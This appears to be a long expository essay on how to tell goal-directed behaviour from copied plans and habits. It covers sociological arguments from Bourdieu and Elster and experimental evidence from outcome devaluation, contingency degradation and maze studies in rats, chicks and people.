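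In a later discussion she argues that people often take the steps towards a distant goal only when others reward each one. They wear seat belts partly because their parents and friends would otherwise think them reckless. Friends' approval also helps them keep exercising and saving for retirement. By contrast, she says that driving a light-coloured car cuts the risk of dying on the road by about 20%, yet hardly anyone mentions this and many people buy dark cars. The comparison is good whether or not her figure is right, because the goal of staying alive is the same in both cases and only the social support differs.

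Salamon thinks that people want things besides status, such as survival and a clean house, but are bad at acquiring urges to take the steps toward them. A commenter objected that people do make long-term plans without special help, such as going to medical school for status or controlling their weight for health, and that they neglect so many other goals because their willpower is limited. Medical school is a weak example, because many others have taken that path and families and teachers encourage it. The point about willpower is stronger, since someone who can pursue only a few goals at once will neglect the rest even if she plans well.

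Inefficiency is therefore poor evidence against goal pursuit until we know what the person believes and how much time and effort the alternative would take. Suppose someone who types with two fingers for two hours a day could take a twenty-hour course that would save her half an hour a day. She would recover the time in forty working days. If she didn't know this, her slow typing is little evidence about whether she wants to save time. If she did know it, had the time, didn't mind the practice and said she wanted her evenings back, her refusal to take the course would count against the goal she claims. It still wouldn't show that she copied her typing from anyone, because a habit she formed alone would make her just as inflexible.

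Schmied says that the average school-leaver who looks at colleges isn't planning for her long-term goals. She looks because everyone does, because nothing else occurs to her, or because the kind of person she wants to be would do it. One reader pointed out that "social learning" can mean learning *from* other people or learning *how to win their approval*, and that the two are easy to confuse. A pupil who applies to colleges to impress her parents, and expects that applying will do so, is pursuing a goal, though it isn't the career she mentions at the interview. Her case would support Schmied only if she kept applying even though neither the degree nor anyone's approval mattered to her.

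### Marriage strategies in Béarn

The idea that behaviour can fit an end nobody has in mind is older than Schmied's essay. In *Structures, habitus, practices*, a chapter of *The Logic of Practice*, Pierre Bourdieu argues that people can make a series of moves that looks like a strategy without intending one. He explains this by *habitus*, the lasting dispositions that people acquire from their upbringing and living conditions. People tend to act in ways that suit their circumstances when those circumstances resemble the ones that formed their dispositions. An observer will think they anticipated the future, when their past prepared them for a future that resembles it.

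This account predicts that if conditions change enough, people will go on acting in ways that suited the old ones. Bourdieu calls this lag hysteresis and gives Marx's favourite example, Don Quixote, who lives as a knight after the age of knights is over. He therefore doesn't treat every behaviour as well adapted, and he thinks it is easiest to see how habitus works when the behaviour it produces doesn't fit the conditions.

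Bourdieu's best-known case is marriage among farming families in Béarn, a region in the Pyrenees. A family wanted to keep its land together, but every younger child was entitled to a share of its value, usually paid in cash when the child married. An 85-year-old man told Bourdieu about a family with one son and five daughters, whose farm was worth 30,000 francs in about 1900. The son first received a quarter, 7,500 francs. The family divided the remaining 22,500 into six shares of 3,750, one for each child, and paid each daughter 3,000 in cash and the rest in linen and clothes. Cash was scarce there, and the daughters' cash alone came to half the value of the farm.

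A bride's dowry could help to pay her husband's sisters, so the whole family had a stake in whom the heir married. He was not supposed to marry far beneath him, because the family would lose honour and might be unable to provide for his younger siblings. He was also not supposed to marry far above him, because he might one day have to return the dowry and because his wife's wealth would weaken his position in the household. Marriages between families of similar wealth kept the farms whole. According to Bourdieu, such strategies come from dispositions that people have absorbed, without anyone needing to calculate them.

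The social theorist Jon Elster objects to explanations of this kind in his 1981 review of *La Distinction*, Bourdieu's book on taste and class. He argues that the useful effects of a practice explain why it exists only if one can show how they keep it going, and he complains that few sociologists do this. He also calls the idea of a goal that belongs to no one incoherent. He is criticizing the philosopher Michel Foucault's account of prisons there, but he thinks Bourdieu has been making a similar argument to Foucault's about schools and inequality. Elster jokes that sociologists who find that everything bad in society serves the oppressors could use the label from a denim jacket he once bought, which said that any fault in the jacket was intentional.

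Elster's objection implies that an explanation of the marriages in Béarn, which isn't the subject of his review, must show how keeping the farm whole led families to go on marrying as they did. Parents may have seen what happened to families who divided their land, and arranged their own children's marriages to avoid the same result. That would be ordinary goal pursuit. Or divided farms may have failed and their owners moved away, while the children on the surviving farms grew up with their parents' ideas of a proper match. In that case an intact farm would be an as-if goal. Both explanations meet Elster's demand, so meeting it isn't enough to show that nobody planned. We would have to know whether families married differently when they foresaw trouble, or whether unsuitable marriages only became rarer over the generations.

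Bourdieu's own evidence points towards planning. A father could secretly favour one child with gifts of cash or fictitious sales, or he could pass over his eldest son if a younger one was about to marry into the neighbouring farm and unite the two properties. One informant recalled parents asking a son how he would pay the younger children, and telling him to leave home if he insisted on marrying the girl he wanted. Bourdieu wrote about the subconscious side of these strategies, but Viazzo and Lynch, in *Anthropology, Family History, and the Concept of Strategy* (2002), conclude that the ones he witnessed were "quite conscious". They also conclude that parents pursued them through many decisions about one child after another.

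Bourdieu says that people have a genuine strategic intention only if they see their strategy as one of several possible ones. Some of these parents seem to meet that test. The father who weighs the claims of two sons must see at least two possible strategies, but he may never have questioned whether the farm should stay whole. If he never did, his upbringing gave him the goal, and he used his judgement to pursue it.

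### Where the first plan came from

Even if people who order a cake in advance are copying others, someone must have been the first to do it. Schmied answers this with cultural selection. He argues that people who happened to behave in goal-directed ways were more successful, which brought them status, and others then copied them. One example he gives is the founder of a technology company, a role that newcomers can now adopt along with advice to work hard, stay flexible and ask for help.

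This is the mechanism that Elster found missing elsewhere, and it doesn't require foresight from the first person. A customer might order a cake too early by mistake and get a better one than usual, and her neighbours might then copy her. To support the claim that a real practice arose this way, we would want evidence that people had tried different ways of doing it, that some worked better, and that others copied those more often. Schmied offers none. He could also be wrong about which behaviour people copy, because behaviour that brings status may spread even if it doesn't help anyone achieve the goal they claim to have.

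Cultural selection also needs time. It might explain why a family boils kidney beans vigorously, since cooks have had many generations to copy one another. But suppose a government creates a new kind of visa and some applicants obtain it in the first month. They had no successful applicants to copy, and there was no time for people to abandon bad ways of applying. They could borrow from applications for other visas, but they still had to decide which parts to use and what to change. Anyone who explains their success without goal pursuit has to say what guided those decisions.

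The visa applicant was surrounded by people doing incompatible things, and he might have chosen what to copy by a simple rule such as "copy whoever others admire" or "copy what most people do". Neither rule requires him to represent the outcome, and such rules may account for much everyday copying, including some copying without understanding. But they can't explain why he read about UK visas instead of Canadian ones if equally many people, equally admired, had gone to each country. If he read about UK visas because he wanted to live in the UK, his goal controlled what he copied, even if he copied every step.

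### Wanting what others want

Perhaps people copy the goals themselves. The French literary critic René Girard argued that people come to desire things because others desire them, and called this mimetic desire. His idea is compatible with goal pursuit, though it is easy to confuse with Schmied's. Suppose Leo never thought about living by the sea until his friend Mara began to look for a house there. If he now looks in villages she never considered and works out what he can afford, he is pursuing a goal, even though he got it from her.

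Leo's wish for the house may also fade if Mara loses interest. This would show that how much he wants it depends on her. He could still have been pursuing the house before then, just as a hungry person is really looking for food even though they stop after dinner.

The blogger TsviBT, in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, proposes that people also get goals by interpreting behaviour that had no such goal. A person in effect looks back at what she has done and asks what someone who did this on purpose would have been trying to achieve. She then adopts that goal and pursues it more consistently than before. She may do the same with the behaviour of parents or leaders. The proposal would explain why people who agree to put a small sign in their window are more likely to agree later to a large, ugly one in their front garden. They would be taking the small sign as evidence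 that they care about the cause.

On this view a copied behaviour can turn into a pursued goal. An apprentice might begin by repeating her master's movements. Later she sees them as attempts to make a joint that holds, adopts that aim, and starts to cut joints he never showed her. If she never did anything new of this kind, TsviBT would call her behaviour "raw copying".

TsviBT doubts, with good reason, that the hypothesis makes testable predictions. Any past behaviour fits many goals, as the example of the chess player who might want to win or lose showed, and TsviBT admits that the hypothesis doesn't specify how people choose among them. Infants pay special attention to snakes, for instance, and an older child might equally conclude from this that snakes are dangerous or that they are good to eat. Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis, since people who have done something good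 may feel entitled to do something bad afterwards.

A more promising test compares what someone does in public with what she does when nobody can find out. Someone who displays a value only to impress others should mostly drop it in private, while someone who has adopted it should keep acting on it. Acting on the value in private can show that she has come to hold it, though she might have acquired it in some way other than by interpreting her past.

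### Three versions of the claim

"People copy their plans" can mean at least three things, and Schmied's essay moves between them. The weak version is that people learn from others how to make long-term plans, and take from others most of the goals, facts and steps in them. This could be true of the visa applicant, the apprentice and the father in Béarn. Evidence could refute this claim about human development, for instance if people who had never met a planner began to prepare for events months away. But the claim leaves open whether a person who now has a plan is pursuing a goal.

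The strong version holds that copied patterns control what someone does while she carries out a long-term plan. Her situation triggers one pattern after another, and the series ends in something useful because of how earlier people selected the patterns. Neither her picture of the outcome nor her beliefs about what leads to it steer her actions. Schmied comes close to this version when he writes that all human behaviour is like the school-leaver's, but he retreats from it when he allows that people imagine a dream job and work backwards.

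The strong version becomes the unfalsifiable one when somebody defends it against every counterexample. If a person does something nobody has shown her, the defender says she recombined pieces she had copied. This is nearly always true if the pieces are small enough. A speaker gets every word in a new sentence from other people, but she didn't copy the sentence, and the origin of the words doesn't explain why she put them in that order. Schmied told a reader that very abstract ways of seeing things, like his, are usually not strictly falsifiable.

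To make the claim testable again, its defender has to say beforehand what the person has seen others do, how large the copied pieces are, and what makes her combine them one way rather than another. The defender can't answer that she picks whichever combination leads to the outcome she wants, because that is goal pursuit. "Work out what you want and find a way to get it" can't count as one of the copied patterns either. Someone may well have learned that routine at school, but she has to represent an outcome to follow it.

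With these restrictions, the strong version implies that people never adjust their plans in ways they haven't copied. A person would never abandon a plan as soon as she learned that its outcome was no longer worth having, drop a step just because it no longer contributed anything, or work out a new route when the usual one was closed. She also would never choose between two equally familiar steps based on which one leads to what she wants.

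Suppose the visa office introduces a rule that nobody has dealt with yet, and the applicant moves his graduation, cancels a trip that would now make him miss a deadline, and leaves the rest of his plan alone. If he did this because of what he expected the changes to achieve, the strong version is not true of all plans. It might still be true of most. To find out, we would have to test many people on many plans, including ordinary ones such as applying to college.

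## Changing how much the outcome is worth

Researchers rely mostly on outcome devaluation to tell goal pursuit from habit. They make an outcome less wanted, then see whether the behaviour that used to produce it declines.

### How the test works

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. The foods were sugar and grain pellets, according to Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused to eat it. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The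 rats that had learned to refuse the earned food pressed less than those that had learned to refuse the free food.

The control rats had also been ill and gone off a food, so illness alone can't explain the difference. In a second experiment, the rats received the two foods in strict alternation within each session, and the result was the same.

The experimenters removed the lever before making the rats ill. Otherwise, the illness might have acted as a punishment for pressing, and a rat could have pressed less without any idea of what pressing was for. Researchers still take this precaution. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, for example, the devaluation procedure began in a separate room and continued in the test chamber with the levers retracted.

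The final test must deliver no food because the rats could otherwise learn from it. Suppose a rat has only a cached value for pressing, *Q*, which it updates after each press according to

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q),$$

where *r* is what the latest press was worth to the rat and *α* is its learning rate. Let *Q* start at 1 for every rat, and let *α* be 0.1. If the lever still delivered the food and the experimental rats now valued it at −1, their *Q* would fall to about −0.3 after ten presses, while the control rats' *Q* would stay at 1. The two groups would soon press at different rates even if no rat represented the food at all. If the lever delivers nothing, *r* is 0 for every rat, and *Q* falls to about 0.35 in both groups.

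Any rat is likely to slow down when a lever stops delivering food, so the experimenters looked for a difference between the groups. To press less than the controls in this test, a rat has to combine two things it learned at different times, that pressing brings sugar and that sugar is now disgusting. Adams and Dickinson later rewarded pressing with food again and confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

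### Practice and habit in rats

Adams reported in 1982 that heavily trained rats kept pressing a lever for a food that had become aversive, while moderately trained rats pressed less. The usual interpretation is that repetition shifts control from the outcome to the situation, until the sight of the lever is enough to trigger a press.

But rats can also ignore devaluation after little training. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes an experiment that Adams published in 1980, in which rats had only five days of training. After Adams devalued their sucrose pellets, the rats pressed the lever as often as the controls while it delivered no pellets. Once it delivered pellets again, they pressed less than the controls, so they did value the pellets less but hadn't acted on this earlier.

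Perez and Dickinson think that the schedule of rewards explains such failures. In the 1980 experiment, a new pellet became available after an average of 60 seconds, and the next press collected it. This is an interval schedule. Pressing faster hardly helps, just as checking a letterbox more often doesn't bring more letters. In the 1981 experiment each press had a fixed chance of producing a pellet, which is a ratio schedule. If *B* is the rate of pressing, the rate of reward *Y* is

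$$Y = nB \quad\text{(ratio)}, \qquad Y = \frac{B}{tB + a} \quad\text{(interval)},$$

where *n* is the chance that a press pays, *t* is the average interval, and *a* is a constant that depends on the experiment. Suppose one press in ten pays on the ratio schedule, and that *t* is one minute and *a* is 1 on the interval schedule. A rat that goes from 20 to 40 presses a minute then raises its earnings from 2 to 4 pellets a minute on the ratio schedule, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 on the interval schedule.

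Perez and Dickinson propose that a rat learns what pressing does by tracking how its rewards rise and fall with its pressing. On an interval schedule, rewards vary little with pressing, so the rat has little to learn from. In a 1983 experiment, Dickinson and colleagues matched the chance of reward per press across ratio and interval schedules, and devaluation still reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule. The result was the same when they matched the rate of reward instead.

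This account could also explain why practice sometimes produces habits, because a rat that always presses at the same rate never sees what happens when it presses less. Nelson found that rats became insensitive to devaluation as their pressing became steady. When the schedule or the size of the reward changed, they appeared sensitive again despite their long training. Rats trained on two levers that produce different foods also stay sensitive on interval schedules. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021), goal-directed control appeared to grow with training. We therefore can't conclude that a behaviour is a habit just because it is well practised.

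### The search for habits in people

Researchers have found it hard to show that practice makes people less sensitive to devaluation. Tricomi and colleagues appeared to do so in 2009. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes their experiment, in which participants pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips when they saw certain patterns on a screen. One group of 16 trained for a single session, and another of 15 for six sessions over three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it, and took a test in which they could press the keys but received no snacks. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were tired of, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

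De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits through practice in five experiments between 2011 and 2016 and failed each time. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their left or right wrist. Some had 2 practice trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the equipment from one wrist. On average, responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and extra practice did not significantly change this pattern.

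A second experiment used loud noises instead of shocks and gave people 4, 48 or 96 practice trials per signal. They again mostly stopped responding to the signal for a noise that could no longer occur. The group with the most practice adjusted at least as well as the group with 48 trials. In the third experiment, 43 people learned which key earned which fictitious coin. They practised with some pictures 32 times and others 160 times before a "stock market crash" made certain coins cost points. They had one second per picture to respond or hold back, but extra practice didn't lead to more mistakes. The last two experiments used the snack task from 2009 and didn't reproduce its result.

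Some of these failures are weaker evidence than others. The students with only two practice trials per signal may not have mastered the shock task, and 160 repetitions are few compared with an everyday habit. But the original finding came from only 31 people, and larger studies haven't supported it either. Pool and colleagues (2021) ran the snack task in several laboratories and fixed their analyses in advance. Gera and colleagues ran it with people lying in a brain scanner. The original participants had also been in a scanner, which might matter because stress can promote habits. In both studies, devaluation reduced responding by similar amounts after one day and after three.

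Pool and colleagues also noticed that about two thirds of their participants pressed roughly as often for the devalued snack as for the other one. They suggested that the task created habits so effectively that many people formed one in a day. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it straight away, so they could have been earning it for later.

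To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and then made one of the outcomes cost money. Among 107 students, three days of training again produced no more persistence than one. Most participants looked goal-directed, though the researchers had expected all of them to. Those who kept responding were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the devaluation. The researchers also reanalysed the data from the two snack studies and found that people persisted more if the devaluation had worked less well on them. They hadn't planned this analysis, but it casts doubt on the idea of one-day habits, because how often someone acts out of habit shouldn't depend on how much she still wants the snack.

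People may nevertheless form habits that they suppress when they have time to think. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) found habitual responses when they forced people to react very quickly, but the same people showed goal-directed control when they had longer to prepare. The coin task also hurried people, but the one second it allowed may have been long enough for them to remember which coins still counted. If habits mostly take over when people have no time to think, habit explains a wrong turn on the road better than it explains a letter that someone spends a week writing.

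### What a decline or its absence shows

If someone promptly does less of whatever produced the devalued outcome, but not less of other things, the outcome's current worth was controlling at least part of her behaviour. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Action* notes that rats often press a lever less after devaluation without stopping, and suggests that a goal and a habit can both influence the same action.

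Behaviour that continues after devaluation is harder to interpret. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that researchers usually infer a habit when they find no difference between responding for devalued and valued outcomes. An experiment may also fail to find a difference because it is too small, or because the participants are confused or never learned which action produced which outcome. In a long test, a difference that is clear in the first few minutes can disappear from the total, because everyone gradually stops responding when no outcome comes.

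The individual may also not know that the outcome has lost its worth. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing in a test without food, unless they had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. A rat apparently has to discover that pellets are less appealing on a fuller stomach. This experience at first seemed to make no difference to heavily trained rats, but it affected their pressing when the experimenters gave them more of it. Their pressing had looked like a habit, but they may have been pursuing a goal with out-of-date knowledge about the food.

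People can have a similar problem with memory. Suppose Ines stopped liking liquorice last year but keeps buying it, and only remembers that she dislikes it when she tastes it. If she stops buying it when a friend reminds her in the shop, it's plausible that she had kept buying it because she forgot. But she could also have been buying it out of habit, since a reminder could interrupt a habit by making her think about what she was doing.

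Alternatively, an individual may choose a whole series of actions for its usual result and then carry it out without checking each step. *Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) describes someone who means to take off only his shoes but takes off his socks as well, and a monkey that had learned to press a series of buttons for a reward and finished the series even when the reward came early. On this view, a goal still controls which series the individual starts, so changing the value of the final result should affect whether the individual starts it, even if changing the value of something in the middle has no effect.

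Dezfouli and colleagues also report that habitual behaviour can become goal-directed again during a long enough test without rewards. They suggest that the series of actions has broken up into separate ones, and the animal can again choose each for its outcome. If the rats' habit were only fading, we would expect their pressing to decline equally whether or not they still liked the food.

People also persist because they have committed themselves to a goal. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, describes an experiment in which people chose between two goals and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to stick with their choice after learning what it would require, even though they hadn't yet put anything into it. Commitment can be useful because it saves people from constantly reconsidering their plans and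 protects them from passing temptations.

Devaluing a person's chosen goal can help distinguish commitment from habit. In another experiment that Holton and colleagues describe, people worked towards a chosen goal while the value of that goal and of the alternatives kept changing. They increasingly ignored changes in the value of the alternatives, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. An experimenter who only made an alternative more attractive could therefore mistake commitment for habit.

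The goal that controls someone's behaviour may also differ from her reason for adopting it. Someone might join a football match for the exercise but want to win once it starts. Telling her at half-time that she has had enough exercise may not make her play less hard, because she now wants to win. It would be more informative to tell her that the result no longer counts. Committed people can also be flexible about means. Someone who has decided to make lasagne may drive to a second shop when the first has run out of pasta sheets, which a habit of visiting the first shop wouldn't explain.

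### A separate system or old information?

Researchers also disagree about what a habit is. Suppose Omar buys almond cake from the same bakery every Friday, and the baker changes the recipe for the worse. Omar might keep going for any of these reasons:

- He hasn't tasted the new cake and expects it to be as good as the old one.
- He has tasted it at a friend's house and disliked it, but going to the bakery still has a high cached value from earlier Fridays.
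- He has turned in at the bakery so often that seeing it is enough to make him do so again.

In the first case, Omar is pursuing a goal with a false belief about the cake. In the second, his information about the *action* is out of date, which is how many computational models treat habits. He isn't pursuing a goal in the strict sense, because how much he wants the cake now makes no difference to what he does. One could still call his behaviour goal pursuit with out-of-date information, because he picks the action that has served him best.

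The third case is a habit that doesn't depend on value at all. Watson and colleagues discuss a theory by Miller and colleagues, who put cached values together with planning under goal-directed control and think that habits come from repetition alone. In a simple version of this idea, the strength *H* of a response in a given situation grows each time the individual makes it:

$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha(1 - H).$$

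This rule has no reward term, unlike the rule for cached values. The standard devaluation test can't distinguish the two, because neither *Q* nor *H* changes when a rat that is away from the lever loses its taste for the food. Their predictions differ when someone keeps repeating an unrewarded action, because *Q* then falls towards zero while *H* keeps rising.

There is good evidence for at least two processes in the brain. Watson and colleagues report that rats press a lever out of habit when one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, stops working. Their pressing becomes goal-directed again when a neighbouring part stops working. Mice can also learn to press a lever for the same food in a goal-directed way in one setting and out of habit in another. But we can't tell from these findings whether the habit process stores old values or only repetition.

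Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence for repetition in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. They trained mice to go left or right for a reward, depending on whether a sound contained mostly low or mostly high tones. They also measured dopamine, a chemical messenger that often signals when a reward is better or worse than expected. In the rear part of the striatum, dopamine instead signalled how unexpected the mouse's movement was, given the sound. If a mouse went left nine times out of ten on hearing a sound, going left again would produce only a small signal.

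This signal shrank as the mice learned the task and grew when the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise. It didn't change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. When the experimenters triggered dopamine release in this area as the mice made a choice, the mice became more likely to repeat it. The same treatment in another part of the striatum, where dopamine did track reward, had no significant effect.

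A brain can therefore strengthen an action because the animal has performed it, regardless of what the action earned. But according to the researchers' model, this signal alone can't teach mice to find rewards. The mice must first learn the right action through ordinary reward learning, and repetition then makes the response more stable. So a habit that doesn't depend on the reward's value could begin as reward-seeking. Testing whether this signal also keeps overtrained rats pressing for food they dislike would require blocking the signal during training and then devaluing the food.

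## Changing what the action leads to

Goal pursuit depends on how much an individual wants an outcome and on what it believes will bring that outcome about. To test the role of these beliefs, researchers change what it takes to get the outcome while keeping the outcome equally attractive.

### Chicks that chased their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, into a straight alley with a food cup they had learned to eat from. Photocells tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did. Walking towards the cup widened the gap, so a chick could eat only by walking away and letting the cup catch up. For the other half, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so a chick could still reach it by walking towards it.

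Suppose the cup starts *D* cm away, the chick walks *x* cm towards it, and the cup moves *k* times as far as the chick. The gap is then

$$D - (1-k)x.$$

A chick that starts 10 cm away and walks 10 cm towards the cup ends up 5 cm from it if *k* is ½, but 20 cm if *k* is 2. If *k* is 2 and the chick walks 10 cm away from the cup, it meets the cup.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute per trial to reach the cup. When only the cup moved, the chicks succeeded in 99% of trials if it moved half as far as they did and in 35% if it moved twice as far. In another version, everything the chick could see moved along with the cup, and the success rates were 94% and 22%. Hershberger then switched the motor off, and every group reached the stationary cup in at least 96% of trials. The chicks were therefore hungry enough and able to walk to the cup, and they usually reached a moving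 cup too, except when it moved twice as far as they did.

One goal explanation is that the chicks wanted the food, believed that walking towards it would bring them closer, and would revise this belief if it proved wrong. They had a hundred trials to revise it, and they could see the food cup retreat as soon as they moved towards it. Most kept chasing it anyway, which counts heavily against this explanation. They may instead have been following an evolved rule to approach food, which works as long as the food doesn't retreat.

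Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, provide evidence that chicks have such a rule. They force-fed newly hatched chicks so that the chicks never got food by approaching it. They then paired a lit key with food under omission training, in which a response cancels the reward. The chicks still approached the key and made feeding movements at it, but responded little to a key that didn't signal food.

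Hershberger didn't conclude that his chicks had no goal. He was testing a theory by William Powers, who argued that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to what they intend to perceive. On this view, the chick intends to see the cup get larger, and its legs respond automatically to the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. Walking forwards normally reduces that difference, but in the experiment it made the difference larger, so the chick walked further forwards. The chick could therefore choose what to approach but not which way to walk. Even if this is right, the chick's approach wasn't goal pursuit in the strict sense, because the chick wasn't acting on a belief about what walking leads to.

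One chick did learn to reach the cup when everything around it moved twice as far as it did, and succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. It walked sideways with its head up until it was facing a piece of glitter tape above the cup, then lowered its head to eat. If it stopped in the wrong place and looked down, it chased the cup away like the other chicks, but soon gave up and went back to walking sideways.

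The chicks for which only the cup moved twice as far also did better at first. They learned to walk away from the cup to some tape on the alley wall that marked where the cup would meet them. But as they got better at this, they began to turn towards the cup too early and then chased it back and forth. They could evidently walk away from the food, but Hershberger thinks the sight of it became more tempting as it came closer.

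### Rewards that come anyway

In *contingency degradation*, researchers teach an individual to earn a reward and then start giving the reward for free. They measure the contingency between an action *A* and an outcome *O* by how much the action changes the chance of the outcome:

$$\Delta P = P(O \mid A) - P(O \mid \text{no } A).$$

Researchers often set these two chances separately for each second, as Hammond (1980) did with 57 rats that pressed a lever for water. In an experiment described in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had a one-in-twenty chance of a food pellet in each second when they pressed a lever. The experimenters then kept that chance the same and added an equal chance of a pellet in each second when the rats didn't press, so Δ*P* fell from 0.05 to 0.

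Free pellets might also make rats press less by filling them up or distracting them. To control for this, the experimenters sometimes gave free pellets of a different flavour from the earned ones. A rat that earns grain pellets and gets chocolate ones for free still has to press to get grain. If it slows down more when the free pellets are also grain, fullness and distraction are poor explanations of the difference.

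Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, went further and made the action counterproductive. Students pressed keys for coins, with a different shape on the screen for each key. During training, they had a 60% chance of a reward each second if they pressed and no chance if they didn't. In the test, the chance was still 60% if they pressed but rose to 90% if they didn't. Over a two-minute block, someone who pressed every second would earn about 72 rewards, and someone who never pressed about 108.

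If practice had made pressing habitual, the students should have found it harder to stop pressing a key they had practised for 24 blocks than one they had practised for 6. Across three experiments with 254 students, Molinero and colleagues found no such effect. In the largest experiment, the share of seconds in which students pressed fell from about 91% to 38% for the less practised key and 40% for the more practised one. Those who kept pressing tended to still believe that pressing produced coins, so they were probably pursuing a goal based on a false belief. The test may also have been too easy to reveal a habit, since the students only had to refrain from pressing.

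Continuing to respond is evidence of habit only if responding has some downside, such as effort. If free coins reduce Δ*P* from 0.6 to 0.3, pressing still raises the chance of a coin, so someone who wants coins should press as often as before if pressing takes no effort. Molinero and colleagues raise this point about *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, which found that people with the disorder responded more than others when an action had become less effective, although they knew how effective it was. This difference appeared mainly when responding still slightly raised the chance of a reward, so people with the disorder might have been trying to earn as much as possible.

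Breaking the link between an action and its outcome also doesn't erase what someone learned from it. In *The status of human goal-directed actions after manipulations of the action-outcome contingency* (2025), Pérez, Oh and Dickinson taught people to perform different actions for different outcomes. An action then stopped producing anything for some people, while for others its outcome came regardless of what they did. Both changes reduced responding. They then devalued one outcome and tested everyone without delivering any outcomes. People still responded less for the devalued outcome, and neither change had significantly weakened this effect. Robert Rescorla had found the same in rats in 1993 after an action stopped producing its outcome.

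This is puzzling at first, because the value of an outcome shouldn't matter to someone who is sure her action no longer produces it. Perhaps people thought the old link might come back, or remembered it alongside the new one. In either case, people who keep responding after an action stops working aren't necessarily acting out of habit. Buabang, Koester and colleagues (2021), in *A Goal-Directed Account of Action Slips*, similarly propose that people who slip into an old behaviour may be relying on what it used to achieve. Jim may have taken the exit for work on Saturday because he was briefly acting on the belief that it led where he wanted to go.

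### Blocking the usual route

In 1930 the psychologist D. A. Macfarlane reported that rats which had learned to wade through a maze could also swim through it with few wrong turns when he made the water deeper. Swimming and wading take different leg movements, so the rats can't have learned only a series of leg movements. Edward Tolman took results like this as support for his view that rats learn where things are and what leads to what.

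Clark Hull, who tried to explain such behaviour by habits, argued that a response learned in one form can generalise to similar forms. A rat that has often waded left at a junction may therefore swim left there without representing the food. Macfarlane's experiment doesn't rule this out, but we can only test Hull's explanation if we say beforehand which responses count as similar. If we count swimming as similar to wading because both get the rat to the food, we are relying on the goal explanation that Hull wanted to replace.

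Also in 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik ran rats once a day through a maze with 14 junctions. One group always found food at the end and another never did. A third group found food only from the eleventh day. Until then these rats made about as many wrong turns as the group that never found food, but on the twelfth day they made about as few as the rats that had always found it. They seem to have learned the layout while there was no food and used it once they had a reason to. Tolman called this *latent learning*.

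Cached values alone have trouble explaining such a rapid change. If a rat passes value back one junction at a time, its first meal makes only the last turn more attractive, its second also affects the turn before that, and the turns at the start of the maze take many days to become more attractive. A rat could learn faster by crediting every turn it took on the way to the food, but it would credit the wrong turns too.

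Hull's later theory offers a better habit explanation. He proposed that the tendency to respond is the strength of the habit multiplied by the attractiveness of the reward, among other things. Suppose leaving the maze was slightly rewarding, so that after ten days the habit of making the correct turn at a junction had a strength of 6 and the habit of making the wrong one 5. If food multiplies both by five, the tendencies to make those turns become 30 and 25. The difference grows from 1 to 5, so the rat makes fewer mistakes without using a mental map of the maze.

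A stronger test would be to close the usual corridor and leave open several others that the rat has explored but never followed to food. If the rat immediately takes the shortest one, and earlier rewards don't explain that choice, it is probably using what it knows about the layout.

An animal can also get round an obstacle by accident. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) point out that a chick facing a barrier may try to get through it, fail, and wander until it happens to come out at the end. Sounds and smells from its cagemates could then guide it the rest of the way. They suggest watching what chicks do once the goal is out of sight. A chick that can't see, hear or smell the goal but still turns towards it must remember something about where it is.

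### Disturbing the outcome

Powers also had a method for finding out what someone is trying to keep constant, which he called the test for the controlled variable. Suppose Lena is cycling along a road and we suspect that she is keeping her front wheel a metre from the kerb. We would test this as follows:

1. Choose a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and work out how far it would move her if she did nothing about it.
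2. Apply the disturbance and measure how far she actually moves. If she moves about as far as predicted, she isn't controlling her distance from the kerb.
3. If she moves much less, find out what cancelled the disturbance. It has to be something that Lena does, such as steering into the wind.
4. Stop her from perceiving her distance from the kerb. If she still keeps it constant, she is controlling something else.

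Say that the wind would push her 40 cm sideways, and that she steers back by nine times whatever error remains. If *d* is the push and *G* is the strength of her correction, the remaining error *e* satisfies *e* = *d* − *Ge*, so

$$e = \frac{d}{1+G} = \frac{40}{10} = 4 \text{ cm}.$$

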